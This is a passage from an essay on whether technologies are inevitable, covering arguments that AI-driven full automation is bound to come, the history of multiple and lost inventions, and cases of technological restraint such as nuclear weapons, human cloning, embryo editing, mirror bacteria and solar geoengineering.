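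For the first step, they cite inventions that several people made independently. They also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. For the second, they observe that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, cities on a grid, a concept of zero and tax officials. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately but both have a lens, an iris and a retina.

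A list of inventions cannot show how many feasible technologies people missed. The Aztec comparison is also better evidence for capabilities than for particular technologies, since the two peoples farmed, built and kept records in different ways. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas argues that the tree of technologies has more viable branches than we would naively assume, citing surprising differences between premodern societies. He also asks whether we can learn much about the modern era from such cases. If Dafoe is right, they may be less informative now than they once were, because few societies today are isolated from their competitors.

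The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth steps, which closely match the conditions for Dafoe's mechanism. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can restrict nuclear power, because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are a fairer test, since nothing else is nearly as destructive. For AI, they use the example of cleaning rooms. A person with better tools still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that AI which only assists people is not a lasting substitute for AI that replaces them.

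The three founded Mechanize, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there and "help accelerate the inevitable". Their stake in the conclusion doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

### Three replies

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that defenders of the thesis narrow it when they meet counterexamples. The essay Drago criticizes begins by saying that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. On nuclear power and human cloning, however, it claims only that people cannot forgo technologies with a decisive advantage. Drago argues that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any possible but undeveloped technology lacked a decisive advantage.

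He is right that the claim narrows, and the narrower version no longer implies that humanity will develop the same technologies in the same order. Defenders of Bostrom's conjecture can likewise avoid refutation by calling a missing capability unimportant. Barnett and colleagues could avoid this problem by naming the decisive technologies beforehand, and they partly do so for full automation. They reasonably say that cloning would take many decades to pay off, so its absence after one generation is weak evidence against their thesis. But this also means that cloning cannot support their thesis.

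Drago's example of renewable energy is a stronger objection. For a long time, nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power before either was competitive, and the price came down. So people can sometimes create the missing substitute on purpose. Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, hopes people can do the same with AI that keeps human workers competitive. The robots in the thousand rooms are a serious problem for this hope, because a substitute that always needs a person may never be as cheap as one that does not.

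He also argues that Mechanize would not need to persuade anybody to join if its goal were inevitable. This is less convincing, because a company can be certain that somebody will build a machine and still want to be the one that sells it.

Ilija Lichkovski, who writes about AI safety, replies that history is too sensitive to small events for technologies to converge, because a few people and moments have enormous effects. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had, there might have been a nuclear war. Lichkovski expects many such differences, across societies and technologies, to make possible histories diverge.

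The example refutes any claim that advanced technology was bound to continue whatever people did in 1983. We can learn less from it about histories in which civilisation survives. In those histories, small differences may grow, or competition may correct them, as when a country that was slow to adopt a weapon buys it from abroad. Lichkovski's argument is therefore strong against strict inevitability and against predictions of when or in what order technologies will appear, but weaker against Bostrom's view that people would end up with the same capabilities by any route.

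The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the assumption that humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now. People may build better tools for coordination, and a civilisation that could form and carry out intentions could choose which technologies to pursue. Kulveit sees a race between those who build such tools and those who build machines that make human labour worthless. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI may itself provoke large political movements and conflicts before the technology arrives, which is a reason to think that opposition could grow quickly.

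In terms of Dafoe's mechanism, Kulveit is saying that there is no enforceable agreement now, but people could make one. The difficulty is that they would have to do so before the technology is built. If an effective agreement and the technology each had a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, they would be equally likely to come first. If the technology's chance were 10 per cent, the agreement would come first only one time in six.

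## Inventions made twice, made late, or lost

Heilbroner and the founders of Mechanize both argued that technology follows a fixed course, citing inventions that several people made independently. If a second inventor is usually close behind, losing the first hardly matters. But people built some machines centuries later than they could have, and whole societies gave up skills they once had.

### Lists of duplicates

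In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, puts the number at 148. According to Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to be the first to apply electricity to the railway, which led Ogburn and Thomas to ask, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

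The sociologist Robert Merton turned the list into a general thesis. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. So even Merton did not think knowledge and tools were sufficient. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", or discoveries made more than once, and called those made only once "the residual cases".

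Merton had some evidence for this. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, which others later made again. Scientists also abandon work when they hear that someone else has finished it, and these near-duplicates rarely get onto a list. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton thought scientists' anxiety about priority showed that single discoveries were really multiples, in which one scientist had finished before the others could.

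Any single discovery can be described this way, so no single one can count against the thesis. A better test would estimate how many possible discoveries are never made.

### Apples and blindfolds

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The number of hands on an apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of *k* hands is

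μ^*k* × *e*^(−μ) / *k*!

Here μ, the average number of hands per apple, is 1. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three and 19 get more.

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others. Kelly gives the total as 1,546 cases, and reports that the numbers of discoveries made by two people, three people, four people and so on fitted a Poisson distribution. In that distribution, triples are μ/3 times as common as doubles, where μ is the average number of times each possible discovery is made. We can therefore estimate μ from a list of discoveries made more than once. If triples are a third as common as doubles, μ is 1, and the formula implies that 37 per cent of possible discoveries go unmade.

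Kelly takes the fit to mean that inventors are nearly interchangeable and that their inventions were bound to happen. The first claim could be true without the second, since Price's apple pickers are perfectly interchangeable and still miss more than a third of the apples.

A defender of Merton can reply that the missed apples stay on the tree. If an average of one person reaches for each remaining apple in every new round, fewer than 1 per cent are left after five rounds. The Poisson pattern is therefore compatible with nearly everything being found eventually, as long as people keep looking.

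The estimate of 37 per cent could also be too low or too high. If there were a second tree of the same size that nobody went near, the list of multiples would be the same, but the share of apples missed would be 68 per cent. If instead people withdraw their hands when somebody shouts that an apple is taken, the list will contain too few multiples. The true μ will then be higher than the estimate, and the share missed will be lower. Nobody can tell from the list alone which of these is happening.

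In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton (2004) sorts explanations of discovery into logic, genius, chance and the spirit of the times. The psychologist Herbert Simon favoured logic. At separate lunches with eight applied mathematicians, he described data that followed an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small ones, and asked for a smooth function to fit both. Within minutes, five of them found Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, which had helped win him a Nobel Prize. However, Simon had already picked out the problem and described the shape of the data, which had taken physicists years.

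An invention that depends on an accident is less likely to be made twice. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley observes that when an invention really did have only one inventor, the reason was often an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

### How often researchers duplicate each other

The economist Matt Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous duplicate discoveries show only that duplication is possible. To find out how common it is, you have to start with all the work in a field. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists, and 63 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened to their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5 per cent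 per project.

Structural biologists usually deposit a new protein structure in a confidential database before they publish it, so its records show when two teams were working on the same protein. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. Such overlap seems to be much rarer among patents. The American patent office used to hold a formal contest when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 contests between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy compares with some 6.3 million patents.

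Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped a project. If somebody else has a constant 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing the result each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent, so a typical paper may well have no replacement in that time.

Important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent, the chance of a twenty-year gap drops to 12 per cent. Clancy thinks ideas are most vulnerable when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

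Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers about 190 historically important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them (55 per cent), Potter found someone else who had seriously tried to make the same thing or at least described a mechanism that might have worked. For 72 (38 per cent), more than one inventor succeeded or came close. This is far more duplication than in ordinary science, but well short of Lemley's claim that almost all significant new technologies have two or more nearly simultaneous inventors. The true figures may be higher because some rivals surely left no records, but Potter could not always establish that the inventors worked independently.

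Potter's broader count includes ideas that were too early. In 1926, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on something like a transistor, and Bell Labs found it when filing its own patent in 1948. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have made a working one with the materials of the 1920s.

### Aluminium in 1886

Aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, but it is hard to separate from oxygen. From 1854 the French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville produced it using sodium, which was expensive, and each pound of aluminium required about three pounds of sodium. According to Today in Science History, Deville's plant never made more than 5,000 pounds of aluminium a year, and nearly all of that went into small luxuries such as brooches and thimbles.

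According to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*, Charles Martin Hall made aluminium in his family's woodshed in Ohio on 23 February 1886. He dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and passed an electric current through the solution. Paul Héroult, born the same year as Hall, applied for a French patent on the same method on 23 April, and Hall applied for an American one on 9 July. The Electrochemical Society notes that two postmarked letters to his brother helped Hall prove he had been first in the United States.

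The Chemical Engineer's *Paul Héroult and Charles Hall* calls the two processes almost identical, with differences such as the size of the anodes (the carbon blocks through which current enters the liquid). Hall also added aluminium fluoride to lower the melting point.

The timing depended on cheap electricity. Chemists had used batteries to extract aluminium from molten salts in 1854, but battery current cost too much for industry. Good dynamos became available in the 1870s, and Héroult's mother spent her savings on one for him. About thirty years after the battery experiments, with cheap electricity available, two young men solved the problem within weeks of each other. If both had failed, Hamilton Castner's cheaper way of making sodium would still have lowered the price of aluminium, though probably by much less.

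This is one of the strongest cases for Merton's view. The metal was obviously valuable, the chemistry was in print, and the missing part had just come on the market. But Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry, so their inventions were hardly independent. Most cases on the lists have this problem, because they come from the connected scientific world of Europe and North America. The lists also omit inventions that were feasible but never made.

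### Scientists cut off from each other

War sometimes divides that world. Kelly describes six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States that worked on nuclear energy in secrecy during the Second World War. All six derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out whether a chain reaction will sustain itself, though they wrote it in different ways and only two used it in their experimental work. Their agreement is not very surprising, because they had all started from the published discovery of nuclear fission and were asking the same question.

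When separated groups of scientists can choose their own questions, they come to work on different ones. Clancy cites research finding that during the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike with every year of fighting. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on similar problems. It is less clear that the separation harmed American mathematics as a whole. Clancy suggests that the most important results may have crossed the border or been found on both sides.

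### Mesoamerica

The longest experiment began when people settled the Americas, more than 15,000 years ago. Everybody in the world then lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. By the time the Spanish arrived, the peoples of Mesoamerica had markets, astronomical calendars and writing, in addition to zero, tax officials and the other parallels between the Aztecs and the Spanish that Mechanize's founders listed. Except for a brief Norse settlement far to the north, we have no good evidence of contact across the Atlantic that could explain these similarities. They are strong evidence that settled societies tend to acquire certain broad capabilities.

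Kelly also argues that different regions made inventions in the same order. He took 53 prehistoric innovations that the archaeologist John Troeng had traced to independent origins in three regions of the Old World. Their order of appearance had a correlation of 0.93 across those regions (1 would mean an identical order), and 0.85 when he added the Americas. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because an invention had to appear in all three regions to be on the list, which excludes everything that only one region invented. Only 22 of the 53 appeared in the Americas, and the first Americans may have brought some of those with them. Some inventions also depend on earlier ones, as woven cloth depends on thread, so their order could hardly have been different.

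Technologies in the Americas and Europe also differed greatly. Mesoamericans made rubber balls more than three thousand years ago by mixing latex with the juice of a vine, while Europeans had no rubber trees and did not learn to make durable rubber until the nineteenth century. Further south, the Incas governed millions of people without writing as we usually understand it. Their officials kept accounts on knotted strings, a technology unlike anything used for record-keeping in Spain.

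The best-known puzzle is the wheel. Archaeologists have found small clay animals from ancient Mexico that roll on wheels and axles, but no carts. The makers clearly understood the principle, and the usual explanation is that they had no animal to pull a cart. Horses had died out in the Americas thousands of years earlier, and the largest domestic animals in Mesoamerica were dogs and turkeys. Porters and canoes moved goods well enough, and much of the country was steep.

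This explanation doesn't account for the lack of wheelbarrows, which people can push without animals. But Europe had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages, so Mesoamericans were not unusual in missing the idea. In late antiquity, people across much of the Middle East gave up carts because pack camels were cheaper. Carts in Mexico were feasible in principle and probably reachable, but without draught animals they may not have justified building roads.

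### The late bicycle

In 1817 the German inventor Karl von Drais built a steerable wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with his feet. It needed no new science and almost no metal. A good wheelwright in 1400 could have made one, so it came at least four centuries later than it might have. Cranks were already centuries old too, but riders in Paris didn't turn the front wheel with pedals until the 1860s.

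The delay was partly due to bad roads and to how few people needed a toy for the rich. It was also not obvious that anyone could balance on two wheels with both feet off the ground. The modern bicycle was much less late. It depended on light wire wheels, good chains, ball bearings, steel tubes and air tyres, most of which became available between the 1860s and 1880s, and manufacturers soon put them together.

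A long delay like the first one is a problem for the claim that invention quickly follows its prerequisites. A defender can count good roads and interested customers as prerequisites, but if whatever was missing counts as one, the claim becomes true by definition.

### Gears, concrete and bone tools

Around 1900, sponge divers near the Greek island of Antikythera found a corroded bronze machine in a Roman-era shipwreck. It had at least thirty gears, showed the positions of the Sun and Moon, and predicted eclipses. Price, who had written about the apple pickers, studied it for many years and dated it to about 80 BC, though other estimates are up to a century or so earlier. The next known machines of similar complexity are the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe, about 1,400 years later. Some of the knowledge survived in between, since Byzantine and Islamic craftsmen made simpler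 geared calendars.

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that set even under water. The concrete dome of the Pantheon in Rome, finished in about 126, is 43 metres across and is still the largest of its kind without steel reinforcement. Large-scale building in concrete stopped in western Europe after the empire fell in the fifth century, though some builders went on using volcanic ash on a small scale. About 1,300 years later, in the 1750s, the English engineer John Smeaton needed mortar for a lighthouse in the sea and worked out which limestones would make one that hardened under water. Modern cement followed in the nineteenth century.

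Modern concrete does the same job as Roman concrete and, when reinforced with steel, much more. People recovered this capability long before they understood the old design. Engineers had been using modern concrete for well over a century when researchers showed, in 2023, how lumps of lime in the Roman mixture could help it seal its own cracks.

The case of Tasmania is disputed. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating scaly fish some 3,500 years ago, and they had resumed neither by the time Europeans arrived. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population was too small to keep up difficult skills. In his model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies usually fall short by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread β, and occasionally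 a pupil surpasses the teacher. With *N* people, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

A larger population contains more lucky pupils, so it can sustain harder skills. If α is seven times β, about 600 people are enough to stop the decline. At nine times β, it takes about 4,500. An island with a few thousand people could gradually lose its harder skills while keeping the simpler ones.

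Critics answer that the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to stop fishing. Seals, shellfish and land animals might have given them more food for less work, and people who fish less and dress differently need fewer bone tools. Fishing was also not obviously their hardest skill, since they continued to hunt seals and make boats. Comparisons between population size and toolkits in other societies have given mixed results. So the evidence shows that a society can do without a technique for thousands of years, but not that it forgot the technique against its will.

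### Concorde and the Moon

People can also stop using a technology they still understand. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. It held only about a hundred people and burned a lot of fuel. Governments also restricted supersonic flight over land because of the noise. As of December 2026, no airline has a supersonic aircraft in service, although the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test plane in 2025 and wants to build an airliner.

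Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has done so in the 54 years since. At its height, the Apollo programme helped push NASA's share of the American federal budget above 4 per cent; that share is now less than half of one per cent. People still have the blueprints and understand the physics, but the factories closed and the engineers retired, so in that sense the capability was lost. NASA's Artemis programme is meant to land people there again, and NASA has had to develop new rockets and spacecraft at great expense.

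| | Possible, or last in use | Adopted or recovered | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-wheeled running machine | by about 1400 | 1817 | at least 400 years |
| Complex astronomical gearing | 1st century BC | 14th century | about 1,400 years |
| Concrete for large structures | 5th century | 18th–19th century | about 1,300 years |
| Tasmanian bone tools | about 1500 BC | not before Europeans came | over 3,000 years |
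| Crewed Moon landings | 1972 | not yet | 54 years so far |
| Supersonic airliners | 2003 | not yet | 23 years so far |

In a post on The Technium, Kelly distinguishes two senses in which a technology might be inevitable. It may be bound to exist at least once, as a prototype, or it may be bound to catch on. He thinks that almost anything that can be built is inevitable in the first sense, because some "mad tinkerer" will eventually build it, but that few inventions are inevitable in the second. The tinkerer argument works for jetpacks but not for Moon rockets, which no tinkerer can afford. The four centuries without Drais's machine suggest that it may fail even for cheap inventions.

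### Clancy's two arguments

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and expected a very different result each time. Clancy asks whether the same would be true of technology in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, and argues each side in turn.

The argument for contingency begins with the number of things people could make. New technologies are largely combinations of old ones. A hundred components can be combined into 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ sets of any size, and each new component doubles the total number of sets. People have tried a tiny and rather haphazard sample of these combinations. Some of the technologies they try get an early lead, often for accidental reasons, and then attract more users and research because they are ahead.

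This is *path dependence*, the tendency of early and sometimes accidental steps to determine which options people take later. A simple model is an urn that contains one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that, before the first draw, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The first few draws influence that value the most. If the more common colour gets more than its proportional share of new balls, one colour nearly always ends up with almost all the balls.

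*Path Dependence* gives a somewhat similar example, the width between railway rails. The British engineer George Stephenson adopted the 4 feet 8½ inches of the mine railways he knew, and later builders had a reason to match the lines they wanted to join. More than half of the world's track now has that width. The QWERTY keyboard is a more controversial example, because economists disagree about whether any rival was much better.

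On the other side, Clancy argues that most of those combinations are useless, so the useful part of the space may be small. Nature has a limited number of regularities, and people can discover the same ones by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead, unlike evolution, which has to produce a creature before selection can test it. Clancy concludes that path dependence is strong but limited. Policy can change the timing, order and details, but major technological paradigms "will tend to show up eventually". He assumes a world where technological improvement is already the rule, which he says is hardly a given.

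The size of the space of possible technologies is a better argument that designs are contingent than that capabilities are. If there are thousands of ways to make electric light, people may be unlikely to choose any particular one, but they need only one of them to have electric light.

### Capabilities, designs and dates

The historical record supports a fairly strong expectation that people will eventually achieve a broad capability, at least when many of them want it and can reach it in several ways, as with farming, record-keeping and cheap metal. Historians mostly study capabilities that somebody achieved, so the record can't supply a percentage. The expectation also depends partly on there having been many separate societies. When western Europe lost a technique, people elsewhere could preserve related knowledge. A civilisation that covers the whole planet has more people and more libraries,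 but it has no neighbour to learn from if it collapses.

Specific designs are much less predictable. Kelly reports that 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. The inventor Danny Hillis told him that tens of thousands of people may think of the same possibility, but only about one in ten gets through each later stage, from imagining how it might work to having a device that lasts. By the end there may be one person left, whose design the rest of the world then uses.

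Dates are the hardest thing to infer. When a problem is famous and the last missing part has just become available, a second inventor may be only a few months behind the first. Even Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, whom Kelly quotes, thinks somebody else would have found relativity, though not for at least ten years. When hardly anyone is looking, the delay can last centuries. Several companies are now spending enormous sums on superintelligence, so if one gave up, the case of Hall and Héroult would be a better guide to the delay than the bicycle. But that case only helps us estimate how soon a rival would catch up, not when someone could build a machine whose missing parts nobody has yet identified.

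## Feasible technologies that people chose not to build

*Technological restraint* is a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people have thought of and could probably develop. The lack of bicycles in 1400 does not count as restraint, because nobody had thought of them. Restraint is a harder test of the claim that whatever can be built will be built. If it has kept even one feasible technology from being built for fifty years, then feasible technologies do not always arrive within fifty years.

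### Counting the cases

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis. Some technologies were delayed, such as mechanised sawmills, which inventors in England avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Others were cancelled, such as the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

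One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they cost too much or worked badly. In Project Westford, the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The needles worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but the electric cars' heavy batteries and short range may be enough to explain it.

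Maas grants that the reasons are hard to untangle, but warns that when a state gives up a weapon because of the risk, later observers tend to assume it would never have worked. Unbuilt weapons also get little attention, so the list may be too short. Both biases are plausible. But nobody has made a matching list of technologies that people considered giving up and then built, so the 160 cases show that restraint happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

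AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, looking for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This excludes technologies that were simply poor value. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then study the promising ones, so their cases are not a random sample either. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that they have investigated: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

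According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the main reason to doubt these cases is that it is unclear who could have collected the benefits. A technology can be worth trillions to the world without giving any particular person or company enough reason to build it. Covid vaccines would have saved many thousands more lives if they had arrived a month or two sooner, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from them.

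The nuclear power study also complicates the objection about cost, because restraint caused much of the cost. Safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply, and the price stayed high. Someone who looks only at today's prices could miss this and conclude that nuclear power simply lost on cost.

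### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then raised the possible number to 25 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). According to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004), Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might acquire the weapons by 1973 and expected many more to follow as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level.

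Of the eight, China, Israel, India and South Africa built nuclear weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. By the end of 1975, seven countries had made at least one nuclear explosive, counting Israel, which does not acknowledge its weapons. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, with an estimated total of 12,187 warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). South Africa is not one of them, because it dismantled its six bombs.

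Most of the states that chose not to build a nuclear bomb could have built one. McNamara's study estimated that Canada was one or two years from a first test and Sweden two or three. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which were abandoned.

Lavoy quotes a 1985 American intelligence memorandum that concluded that governments had wanted the bomb less than analysts once thought, and that the disadvantages of getting it had grown. The superpowers had worked together to discourage other countries from acquiring it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave them a legal framework for doing so. West Germany and Japan also had American protection. Three years before the memorandum, another American estimate had treated the further spread of nuclear capabilities as a matter "more of when rather than if". Since then Pakistan and North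 Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa has given up its own.

Restraint has limited the spread and use of nuclear weapons, but it did not prevent their development. The United States built them less than seven years after the discovery of fission. No country has used one in war since 1945, and they have spread slowly for six decades, but both records could end. In May 2026, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became the third in a row to close without an agreed document. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that it deadlocked over Iran.

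### Cloned and edited children

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Over the next few years, many people expected a human clone to follow. Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine *WIRED* regularly told its readers to get used to the idea, because a rogue laboratory would do the research if the American government would not fund it. In 2002 a company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby but never produced evidence.

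Nobody has shown that a cloned human being exists. An opinion article in The Guardian says that cloning a person has been technically possible for over a decade, which is probably right in the sense that somebody could try. American scientists made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013. Chinese scientists reported two cloned monkeys in 2018, but they had to implant embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get them. Nobody knows whether a cloned child would be healthy, because finding out would require experiments that people refuse to do.

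Restraint on heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that a child can pass on, has failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born the next year, and a Chinese court then sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. So people can do this kind of editing crudely, but restraint has kept it out of ordinary medical use in the eight years since the announcement.

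Several companies set out to change that. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) describes two, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* (Center for Genetics and Society) describes a third, Bootstrap Bio, which was reportedly considering trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025, and Undark (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. A *WIRED* article reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society gives money problems and internal conflict as the reasons.

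These look more like ordinary business failures than results of restraint, though a product that is illegal in the largest market is presumably harder to fund. KQED reports that Preventive, which cannot lawfully create a baby from an edited embryo in the United States, has been looking at other places, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, now runs another company in New York, which is testing ways to repair faulty genes in cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated a call for a moratorium of at least ten years, arguing that there is little medical need for the technique, that nobody has shown it to be safe, and that society has not settled the ethical questions.

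### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Chemists have made mirror-image versions of some proteins, including an enzyme that copies genetic information, but nobody has assembled a living mirror cell.

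In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* asked researchers not to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. The molecules in these bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural ones. Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria with molecules shaped to fit their targets, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it found enough nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it could spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that making one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

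In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss what limits to set on the research, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Scientists disagree about whether to work on the cellular machinery that would produce mirror-image proteins cheaply. Some chemists do not want to give up this work, because the body breaks these proteins down slowly and they could make useful drugs. Others see the machinery as one of the last steps before a living mirror cell.

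If this restraint lasts, it will have kept anybody from gaining the capability, which is roughly what Ćirković meant by finding the black balls and leaving them in the urn. But it has lasted only two years, and nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium. The restraint won't really be tested until a good laboratory could make one in a year or two.

### Solar geoengineering

When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or so. Aircraft could do something similar on purpose. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost between 1 and 10 billion dollars a year and could be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year to the world by mid-century. It might also change rainfall and damage the ozone layer. If people stopped suddenly after many years, most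 of the warming they had held back would arrive quickly.

Stratospheric aerosol injection was proposed as early as 1974, but for decades climate scientists published little on it, partly for fear of weakening the case for cutting emissions. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke this taboo in 2006, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than fifty in 2009. By March 2023, according to AI Impacts, researchers had planned two outdoor tests in the stratosphere but carried out neither. Environmental groups, sometimes together with indigenous groups, had persuaded advisory committees and governments to refuse permission. Governments then gave the lack of tests as a reason not to go further.

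The restraint has weakened since. A small American company, Make Sunsets, has been releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and selling credits for the cooling. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund several small outdoor experiments, and an Israeli-American company, Stardust, raised 60 million dollars to develop reflective particles. But 52 years after the proposal, no country has tried to cool the planet.

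This is probably the best of the four cases for the view that people can resist a cheap and effective technology. Its weakness is that no single country has a large incentive to act. The trillions in benefits would be spread across the whole world, and AI Impacts puts the net gain to a single large country at around 10 billion dollars a year. In return, that country's government would have to accept the blame for every flood and drought that followed.

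| | What restraint has held back | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Use in war, and spread to most countries able to build them | 81 years for use, about 60 for spread |
| Human cloning | The birth of a cloned child | About 30 years since Dolly |
| Heritable editing | Medical use, after three births | 8 years since the first births |
| Mirror bacteria | The capability itself, though it is still out of reach | 2 years |
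| Solar geoengineering | Large-scale use and most outdoor tests | 52 years since the proposal |

### Do bans last only when little is at stake?

Most of this table fits the view of Mechanize's founders, who think bans fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. They cite three failed attempts at restriction: Catholic monarchs could not contain the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and the American government abandoned its 1990s attempt to restrict strong encryption within five years.

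Cloning, heritable gene editing and mirror bacteria all fit their account. A clone gives a country no advantage for at least a generation. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing would help only in rare cases or for enhancement. Chemists can make small mirror-image molecules without a cell, and an army that released mirror bacteria as a weapon would probably infect its own side.

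Solar geoengineering fits less obviously, because its benefit would be large and would arrive within a year or two, faster than any other way of cooling the planet. But it would cool rival countries too, so no country would gain an advantage over another, and Dafoe's competition mechanism gives nobody a reason to hurry.

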